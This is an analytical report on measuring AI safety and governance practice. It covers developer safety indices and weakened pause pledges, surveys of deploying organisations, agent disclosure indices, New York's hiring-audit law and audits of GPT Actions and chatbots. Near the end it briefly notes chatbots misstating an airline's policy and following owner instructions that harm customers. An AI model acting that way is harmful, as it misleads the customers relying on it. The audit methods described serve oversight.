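The widening comes from the two companies that were not in the 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Both scored low, which moved the median from fourth place to fifth, and there is a big drop between Meta in fourth and Z.ai in fifth. Among the original seven, the gap narrowed by 0.07. Six of them improved, and only xAI got worse, falling from 1.23 to 0.65. (xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, so some of its fall may be due to silence.)

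A narrowing of 0.07 is too small to mean much, since a difference of a third of a grade in one or two domains at one company would produce it. The institute also went from 33 indicators to 37, dropping two tests of how well models resist attacks and adding indicators on military work and major incidents. The panel grew from six reviewers to seven, and only four people served on both. The current panel could separate real change from stricter or softer marking by regrading some of the 2025 evidence. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that the gap among the original seven companies stayed about the same.

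### When the best practice gets worse

The gap can also narrow because the leaders do less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some kind of pledge to pause development if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that all four had weakened or abandoned their pledges. Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers judged that Meta had backslid on its pledge and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its own.

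When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it explained that its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised for future models may also be impossible for one company to achieve, such as security that would stop the most capable state hackers.

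The other main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The old policy had a further problem, according to GovAI, because a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a good reason not to admit crossing it.

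The critics reply that a promise is most useful when keeping it requires sacrifice. One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. It notes that breaking a promise to pause will anger the public more than publishing a report that admits high risk and then releasing the model anyway.

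Still, Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy contained a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and added a list of nonbinding safety goals and a public risk report every three to six months. GovAI concludes that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept. Anthropic's stated practice therefore got worse, while its documented practice stayed about the same or improved a little.

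Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that these conditions are demanding, because several well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause.

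The scores reflect none of this. All four companies' safety framework grades rose between the two summers: Anthropic's from C to B-, OpenAI's from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, and Meta's from D+ to C-. Their frameworks had become fuller in other ways, and the panel had changed. Judging whether best practice has fallen therefore means following individual practices as well as total scores. For example, in summer 2025 Anthropic was the only company that had run trials with human participants to test whether its models could help people cause biological harm. A year later, reviewers found no such trial for any company's flagship model. On the other hand, only OpenAI had a published whistleblowing policy in 2025, and Anthropic has since published one too.

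### Counting what companies disclose

Another approach is to count what companies disclose rather than judge how safe they are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from, how much energy training used and how they enforce their usage policies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

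Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit reports containing information that had never been public, which accounts for much of the improvement. In 2025 they made the criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they explain about half of the fall. (The comparison is rough, because the 2024 average includes five companies that have since left the index.) Companies also cooperated less in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

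Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, which no change of criteria can explain. Meta's total fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, probably too much for stricter marking alone to explain.

Meanwhile, the best score rose from 54 to 85 to 95, so the gap between the top company and the average grew from 17 points to 27 to 54. IBM, the 2025 leader, is the only company that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, according to Stanford University (2025). It also gives auditors and other outsiders access to the data.

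Wan and colleagues found that companies generally report tests of their models' risks but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may do well for reasons unrelated to how it behaves in use.

Many models have no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 specific models. The result was available by launch for only nine of those. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

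The share of those models that someone tested could be from 3.6% to 100%. It is almost certainly above the minimum, because ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese research institute that tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and mostly reports its results without naming the models. The 857 releases also date back to when few companies anywhere published safety results, and they presumably include many minor variants of the same model. A count of recent flagship models would be fairer, but it would also need to include American and European companies to measure a gap.

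### Why the rankings disagree

Anthropic ranks first in the institute's index but is in the middle group for transparency, far behind IBM, which the institute doesn't grade. SaferAI, which read only the written frameworks, scored Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel graded Google DeepMind more than half a grade above Meta.

Much of this comes from the questions asked. About a third of the transparency indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, labour, electricity and water. A company could disclose all of that and still have no plan for a model that proves dangerous. The institute asks more about dangerous abilities, whistleblowers and control of future systems, topics on which a company that sells modest models to businesses may have little to report.

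The companies' incentives differ too. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were the most transparent, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all placed in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Effort also matters, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left the work to the researchers.

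The indices rank the worst companies more consistently than the best. xAI and Mistral are in the bottom three of both the institute's index and the transparency index. It is therefore safer to say that a company lags behind its peers than that it is the best, and anyone who calls a company the best needs to say which practices they mean. IBM is a reasonable reference point for a study of how much customers can learn about a model before buying it, but OpenAI is a better one for a study of tests for dangerous abilities.

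### What an auditor could add

Scorecards mostly depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also says it has to assume that their official reports are true. An auditor with inside access could check both the security and the reports.

Some of the most useful checks would be quick and simple. For example, an auditor could find out when each company finished outside testing of a model and when it began using that model widely inside the company. A dangerous model can do damage before its public release, for example if someone steals it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after some period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how the two were timed, so OpenAI's candour could make it look worse than companies that do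 the same thing or test even later.

Companies already hire outside testers, but the institute's reviewers doubt that these testers are independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay theirs, and other companies say little about whether testers are free to publish what they find. Payment alone shouldn't disqualify a tester, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. Payment becomes a problem if a company can drop a tester for reporting bad results or keep those results private.

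Anthropic has taken some steps towards real auditing. Under its February policy, an outside party checks once a year whether it has followed its own main procedures. GovAI notes that the policy also requires outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports, with little or no redaction, but only when a model is extremely capable and the public version of the report leaves out a lot. In February, none of Anthropic's models met that condition, though the company was running trial reviews. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations that could do more. GovAI replies that a commitment to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

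The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The measured gap can depend on which companies the auditors examine. If they examined only the top company and found that its practice deserved 2.3 instead of 2.66, the gap to the median would shrink from 1.78 to 1.42, although no company had changed anything. An audit of a quieter company could also shrink the gap by finding good work that the company never published. After one audit of Anthropic, a researcher would therefore learn more about the gap from an audit of Z.ai or Alibaba than from a second audit of Anthropic.

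## Surveying the organisations that use AI

A panel of experts can study nine developers closely, but nobody can do that for the many thousands of businesses that use AI. Researchers can study typical deployers with less work by reading what organisations publish or by surveying them. Published material leaves out any practices that organisations don't disclose. Surveys miss the organisations that don't answer, and they rely on the honesty and knowledge of those that do.

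Good practice looks rare in a recent international study based on documents but common in another based on managers' answers.

### Reading what companies publish

The AI Company Data Initiative is a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the initiative's first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors.

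The researchers collected each company's annual reports, privacy policies, web pages about AI and similar documents. A large language model then used them to fill in a questionnaire, marking a practice as present only if a document stated it explicitly. Anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

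Most of the companies are large. The researchers gave more places to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, then ranked the companies in each sector by market value and number of employees. They aimed to draw about 60% of the companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and they let investors nominate companies.

| Practice | Companies with public evidence of it |
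|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment (a study of the harm an AI system could do) | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of the company's AI models | 2.7% |

The figures fall as the practices get closer to daily work. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies often don't turn their strategies into working controls. That may be true, but some of the pattern probably reflects what investors like to read, since a company has good reason to tell them about its strategy and little reason to publish a list of its models.

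Companies that disclose one practice also tend to disclose others. Of the 836 companies that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight, compared with about 6% of the remaining companies. This may be because companies that are careful in one way are careful in others, or because some companies just publish longer reports.

### Asking the people in charge

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes a survey run with the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey covers "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety.

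According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the latest wave of its AI trust maturity survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations across industries and regions, though none in China. The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the previous wave was larger, with more than 750 leaders in 38 countries.

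Between the two waves, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The average "maturity" score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale with four levels:

- Level 1: the organisation has developed basic practices.
- Level 2: it is integrating them into its work.
- Level 3: all the necessary practices are in place.
- Level 4: comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational.

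An average of 2.3 therefore means the typical organisation is still introducing the basics. Only about 30% reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in controlling AI agents.

Respondents most often named gaps in knowledge and training (59%) and limited budgets or other resources (48%) as obstacles. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. If their answers are accurate, training would help more than persuading executives, although managers may be more willing to report a lack of training than to criticise their bosses.

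McKinsey also found that organisations scored an average of 2.6 if they had given responsibility to a specialist AI governance role or an internal audit and ethics team, and 1.8 if nobody was clearly responsible. The difference doesn't prove that appointing someone raises the score. Organisations that already take the subject seriously are more likely to appoint someone, and the score partly measures governance.

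The improvement between the waves is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With random samples of these sizes, chance would rarely move the no-policy figure by more than about four points, and it fell by 13. The samples may have differed in other ways, though. A different mix of regions can't explain all of the rise in maturity, because the average rose in all four regions, by 0.1 to 0.4. McKinsey also added a section on controlling agents to the second wave, and organisations did badly on it, which probably held the average down.

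The 11% figure may be too low because it comes from a question about the effects of responsible AI policies, in which "have not implemented" was one answer option. Another 20% of respondents chose "none" or "no significant impact", and some of them may have chosen those answers because they had no policy. If all of them had no policy, the true figure would be 31%.

### Why the results differ so much

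Much of the contrast comes from differences in the questions asked. In the McKinsey survey, only 5% of organisations reported that no department had primary responsibility for AI governance. Respondents named information security most often. If a company's head of IT security also looks after AI, McKinsey would correctly count it as having someone in charge, while a researcher reading its annual report might, also correctly, find no AI team and no board oversight.

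A one-page rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot counts as a responsible AI policy, even though it doesn't cover human oversight. So 89% of organisations could have some policy while far fewer have one that requires a person to supervise the AI.

The second cause is that some companies don't mention a subject. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO rightly coded unclear cases as "insufficient information", but their 87.6% without a human oversight policy includes both companies that said they had none and companies that didn't mention one. The true share with a policy could therefore be anywhere from 12.4% to 100%.

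This caution is easily lost when people repeat the results, even people close to the study. The report found that 72% of companies "do not report" any impact assessment of their AI. Fowler (2026), a director at the foundation that ran the study, wrote in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments". The article also changes what another percentage is a share of. In the report, 18% of all companies assess the effects of AI on data protection, which would be about 535 companies. In the article, it is 18% of the companies that do any kind of assessment, which would be about 150.

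A follow-up survey could estimate how many of the silent companies have a policy on human oversight. Suppose researchers picked 200 of them at random and asked each for its policy, and 60 produced one. That is 30%, so the estimate for all companies would rise from 12.4% to about 39% (12.4 + 0.3 × 87.6). Surveying 200 companies would cost far less than surveying all 2,972.

Self-reporting biases results in the opposite direction, because people tend to judge their own organisations kindly. For the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the market research firm Fifth Quadrant asked 418 people who make decisions about AI how well their organisations were doing and which of 45 specific practices they had put in place. On human control of AI, 58% rated their organisation at least eight out of ten, but only 23% had introduced specific oversight measures suited to systems that learn or act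 on their own.

Fifth Quadrant puts the gap at 35 percentage points, but its size depends on which practice one compares with the rating. A less demanding practice, having some way for a person to intervene in AI decisions, was in place at 37% of the organisations, which makes the gap 21 points. Either way, many people gave high ratings without having the practices to support them. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* cites an earlier edition of the index that also found a gap, with 82% of businesses believing they practised responsible AI and fewer than 24% having concrete measures.

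These Australian figures are the best indication of actual practice. They are self-reported, and everyone in the sample was using or introducing AI, so they should be on the high side. Even so, they range from 23% to 37% for human oversight, which is much closer to the 12.4% found in public documents than to the 89% that seem to have some policy. Document searches probably understate human oversight, but a general question about policies overstates it by more.

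The choice of organisations also helps explain the contrast between the two studies, although company size explains less than one might expect because both lean towards large organisations. These tend to have more formal practices, so both studies probably overstate what the typical business does. The more important difference is that McKinsey questioned people whose jobs involve managing AI or investing in it, so an organisation with nobody in such a job is unlikely to have taken part. The AI Company Data Initiative chose companies by size and sector, regardless of how much AI they used, and some of the companies that disclosed nothing may have had little AI to oversee.

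Estimates of how many businesses use AI show how much the sample can matter. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO quote a McKinsey figure of 88% for 2025. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts the share of Canadian businesses that had used AI in the past year at 19.2%. The estimates differ in the countries they cover and how they define AI use, but also in the kinds of businesses they sample. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 36% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey on AI use worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, though very few businesses are that large.

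### Including small firms

The best way to learn about ordinary businesses is to survey a random sample of all businesses, including very small ones, as the UK government does each year for cyber security. Surveys that cover only firms with specialist security staff miss most businesses, because firms with fewer than 50 employees rarely have such staff (DSIT and Home Office, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*).

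DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses, more than half of which had fewer than ten employees. It included questions about AI for the first time. Between August and December 2025, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting or considering them. Within this combined group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

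McKinsey asked about a similar subject and found that 61% of the organisations it surveyed were actively reducing cyber security risks from AI, much higher than the British figure. The British figure is lower partly because it includes businesses that were only considering AI. But even if every business with security practices had already adopted AI, the share of adopters with such practices would be only about 35%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the kinds of business surveyed and the wording of the question.

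Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Large firms are also more likely to have formal practices, but the size of the gap depends on the practice and on how small the smallest firms in the sample are.

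| Measure | Smallest firms in the survey | Largest firms in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI score out of 100 (Fifth Quadrant) | 40 (20–99 employees) | 47 (1,000 or more) |
| Public evidence of an independent AI ethics resource (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO) | 6% (lowest market value) | 16.4% ($50 billion or more) |
| Formal cyber security policy (DSIT and Home Office) | 31% (under 10 employees) | 89% (250 or more) |
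| Cyber security training in the past year (DSIT and Home Office) | 14% (under 10 employees) | 84% (250 or more) |

The small Australian difference of seven points is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees and firms that had no AI. Fifth Quadrant also recruited respondents from an online panel instead of picking firms at random. Its scoring gives two points for a practice in place and one for a practice only planned, so a firm that planned every practice but had none in place would score 50, above the average of 43.

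Australia also has a monthly survey of smaller firms. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) describes waves of at least 400 owners and decision-makers, weighted by industry, state and number of employees. The weighting corrects the balance between small and medium firms, but it can't correct the bias that arises if owners interested in AI are more willing to respond.

The cyber security figures suggest that AI surveys might find a wide gap between large and small firms if they reached the smallest ones. Companies have had decades to get used to cyber security, yet the share with a written policy still differs by 58 percentage points between large and micro businesses. Micro businesses are so numerous that the figure for all British businesses, 36%, is close to the 31% for micro businesses alone. Counting employees instead of businesses would give a higher figure, since large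 firms employ so many people.

Still, a small firm can be careful without having formal practices. In a three-person firm, the owner may read every AI-drafted email before it goes out. That is better human oversight than many large companies have, but a survey of written policies would not record it.

### The gap among deployers

The Australian survey also allows a comparison between typical deployers and the best ones, which is fairer than comparing typical deployers with frontier developers. Fifth Quadrant puts the top 12% of its organisations in a "Leading" group, which had introduced 32 or 33 of the 45 practices on average. The median organisation belongs to the "Developing" group, which averaged 11 or 12. The practice gap between the two groups is about 21 practices, or nearly half of the list.

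All of these practices already exist at other Australian organisations, so this is mostly an adoption gap. Not every organisation needs all of them, but some are basic. More than two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems built by someone else, yet only 21% had assessed a supplier's performance claims when planning to use a model whose workings they couldn't see. Even in the Leading group, only half had done so.

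Nobody checked the answers, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the survey found. It is smaller if the Leading group exaggerated more than the others, and larger if its members answered more accurately because they had more formal records.

### Writing a question that someone can check

A weak survey question might be "Does your organisation ensure appropriate human oversight of its AI systems?" Almost anyone can answer yes. The respondent decides what "appropriate" means, "AI systems" could be anything from a spam filter to a tool that rejects job applicants, and the question doesn't specify a period.

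A stronger version would be "Think of the AI tool that your customers use most. In the past 30 days, has an employee checked any of its answers against your company's policies? If so, when was the last check, how many answers did it cover, and can you send us the record with personal details removed?" The answer options should include "yes, with a record", "yes, but without a record", "no", "don't know" and "we have no such tool". An airline that could answer "yes, with a record" would have had a fair chance of noticing that its chatbot was misstating the bereavement policy.

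The separate answers prevent several of the problems above. A bakery with no chatbot doesn't count as a failure, and a manager who doesn't know isn't forced to guess. A "don't know" option matters even when the survey reaches the right person. When DSIT and the Home Office asked whether businesses followed certain recognised security standards, 18% of respondents didn't know, although each was the person most responsible for cyber security in their business.

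Even asking when a policy was last reviewed changes the result. In Britain, 36% of businesses have a cyber security policy, and 77% of those had created, updated or reviewed it in the past year. So only about 28% of all businesses have a policy that somebody has looked at recently.

Asking for a certificate is stricter, but it can miss organisations with good protections. In the same survey, 24% of businesses reported having all five of the basic kinds of protection it covered, such as firewalls and malware protection, but only 5% reported following Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certification scheme for those five areas. Exaggeration may explain some of the difference, but DSIT and the Home Office suggest that some businesses, particularly medium and large ones, meet the standard without seeking the certificate. Asking for a record of an actual check is better, because a company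 can produce one without paying for certification.

Deployers also can't be expected to know which safeguards they inherit. A question such as "Does your provider monitor your AI for unsafe behaviour?" mostly tests whether the respondent has read the provider's documentation. It is better to ask which AI product the company uses and how its software connects to that product, and then look up the safeguards. A software developer at the company could answer in a minute, and the survey would distinguish between OpenAI customers with different levels of monitoring.

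Researchers can check a random sample of the answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms answer yes, and the researchers ask 50 of those, picked at random, to produce the record. If 30 can, about 60% of the 400, or 24% of all the firms, have a documented practice. Because 50 is a small sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 29%, but that is still far more informative than the original 40%. Firms that refuse to share their records need to be counted separately.

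Questions like these take longer to answer, so busy owners of small firms may give up. We would probably learn more about typical practice from a survey with five of them than from one with 45 tick-box questions.

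## Auditing deployed products and agents

Auditors can check a company's practices instead of taking its word for them. The easiest way is to read what the developer has published about its product. Checking whether companies have followed a specific rule gives stronger evidence, and using the live product and recording what it does gives the strongest.

### Reading the documents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined the public documents for 30 AI agents as of the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they selected prominent, general-purpose products that could carry out most of a task alone and that anyone could use without programming. A product counted as prominent if, for example, it attracted 10,000 searches or its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13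 platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as sales and support.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent. Eight concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "None found" when their search turned up nothing.

Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only these four of the 13 agents with very high levels of autonomy.

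All four come from frontier developers. Most of the other companies build agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the index gives them no credit for tests of the underlying model. This seems right, because a test of Claude can't cover the tools and permissions that another company adds to it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers use the model's safety work to "tick the AI safety box".

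Companies disclosed internal safety testing for five of the 30 agents, so the share that had been tested could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 25 were tested without disclosure. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, which could have narrowed the range, but only 23% replied and only four gave substantive comments. A company with good test results has a reason to send them when asked, so the true share is probably well below 100%, although most companies may simply have ignored the email.

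The index can also be used to roughly calculate the practice gap in disclosure. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the average agent had it in 3.5, a gap of 4.5 fields. Chat applications averaged 4.5 fields and business platforms only 2.7. These counts measure how much outsiders can learn, and a field can be filled by bad news, such as a security hole listed under "known incidents".

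Documents are especially uninformative about the business platforms, because the customer makes many of the safety decisions. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up. On HubSpot's platform, an agent's actions need human approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot's documentation shows which safeguards a customer could have, but an auditor would need to check the customer's settings to learn which ones are on.

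A sample of prominent products can't represent all agents. To estimate typical disclosure, a researcher could pick 60 at random from AIAgentsList.com, which lists more than 600, and search for the same eight items. An item fails in this kind of audit when the researcher finds no evidence of it in a fixed-length search of places chosen beforehand. Without those limits, a more patient researcher will record fewer failures. Even careful coding can change. The Cambridge press release in February 2026 reported 198 empty fields in the whole index, while the later paper reports 227 for the same cut-off date.

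### Checking compliance with a rule

A legal duty to publish can make silence easier to interpret, but this depends on how the law is written, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, lists two main duties: to have a "bias audit" of the tool done within the year before using it, and to notify candidates about the tool. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites.

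A bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers (5%), notices from 13 (3%), and both from 11.

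Even 5% may be too high for the employers in the study's target group. The researchers drew their sample at random from 511 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships. But the 511 also included employers found in a pilot study, 14 of which the researchers already knew had posted audits. A random draw of 391 would include about 11 of those 14, which would mean that only about seven of the other 380 employers had posted an audit, or 2%.

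It would be wrong to conclude that 95% or more of employers broke the law. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, with different legal consequences:

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Not if it is right |
| It uses a tool and doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
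| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to see |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |

Employers have a lot of freedom to place themselves in the second row. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and applicants would notice no difference.

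Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether. An employer can therefore have no audit because the law led it to avoid the tools.

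The compliance rate is the share of employers that post an audit divided by the share that the law covers, assuming that only covered employers post one. In the study, 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, or about 5%, had posted an audit. About half of the covered employers complied if the law covered 10% of the 267, but only about a tenth did if it covered 50%. Nobody knows the true share, so an auditor should ask a random sample of employers which hiring software they use and how they weigh its output before looking for audits.

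Another solution is to follow employers that have already posted an audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, because the city kept no public register. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue). They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The organisations behind the other 12 had used or sold such a tool the year before, so their missing reports are more suspicious than one from an employer picked at random, although some may have stopped using the tool.

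Posting an audit doesn't show that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 separate audits in the 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants in an audit belonged to whichever group would look worst, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the applicants whose details were known. Some auditors tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which provide no evidence about real applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

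The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The researchers suspect that some employers withhold bad results, and several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lawyers might well advise an employer to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant sue.

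Inspectors can disagree about the same documents. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies. The city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints or violations recorded by the city is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

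The department agreed to improve, including by interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps would show whether an employer uses a tool and how much weight it gives the score, which a search of its website can't show. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

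An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a rule that applies to every product in the sample. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through "Actions". It explicitly forbids Actions from collecting passwords, so an auditor doesn't have to ask whether a builder was exempt. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions and used a language model to classify the data that each Action gathers. It found that several Actions collected sensitive information such as passwords.

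The researchers also compared the data that Actions collect with their privacy policies, and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. This figure is much easier to interpret than the 5% of New York employers. The researchers already knew that the Actions collected data, so silence in a privacy policy was a failure to disclose.

*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 potentially risky GPTs for problems such as academic fraud, which conflicts with OpenAI's policies. Sampling potentially risky GPTs is a good way to find violations, but it can't show how common they are across the store.

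### Testing the live product

Auditors have to test a custom GPT's answers separately from its data collection. To check whether custom GPTs follow OpenAI's policy, an auditor could draw a random sample from the store and give each GPT, and ordinary ChatGPT, the same set of requests that the policy forbids. When a custom GPT complies with a request, the weakness probably comes from OpenAI's model if ordinary ChatGPT also complies, and more likely from the builder's instructions if ordinary ChatGPT refuses.

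Customer-service chatbots are harder to sample because no single store lists them all. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plugins. A researcher could group those sites by plugin supplier and type of business, then pick 200 at random from across the groups. Sites with the same supplier may share faults, so a hundred shops that run one plugin on its default settings provide much less evidence than a hundred shops with different plugins.

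The auditor also has to decide whose rules the chatbot should follow. An airline's chatbot that misstates the bereavement policy fails the airline's standard but may break none of the model provider's rules. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* raises the problem that a chatbot's owner can instruct it to pursue a goal that harms the customer. The chatbot may then follow its instructions perfectly and still give bad advice, which a test based on the owner's policy would record as a success.

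Many researchers test models through an API instead of testing the live product, because it is faster and cheaper. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), for example, describes simulated conversations between vulnerable users and nine models. The researchers used an API, so their results don't necessarily apply to the apps that people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) addresses this problem.

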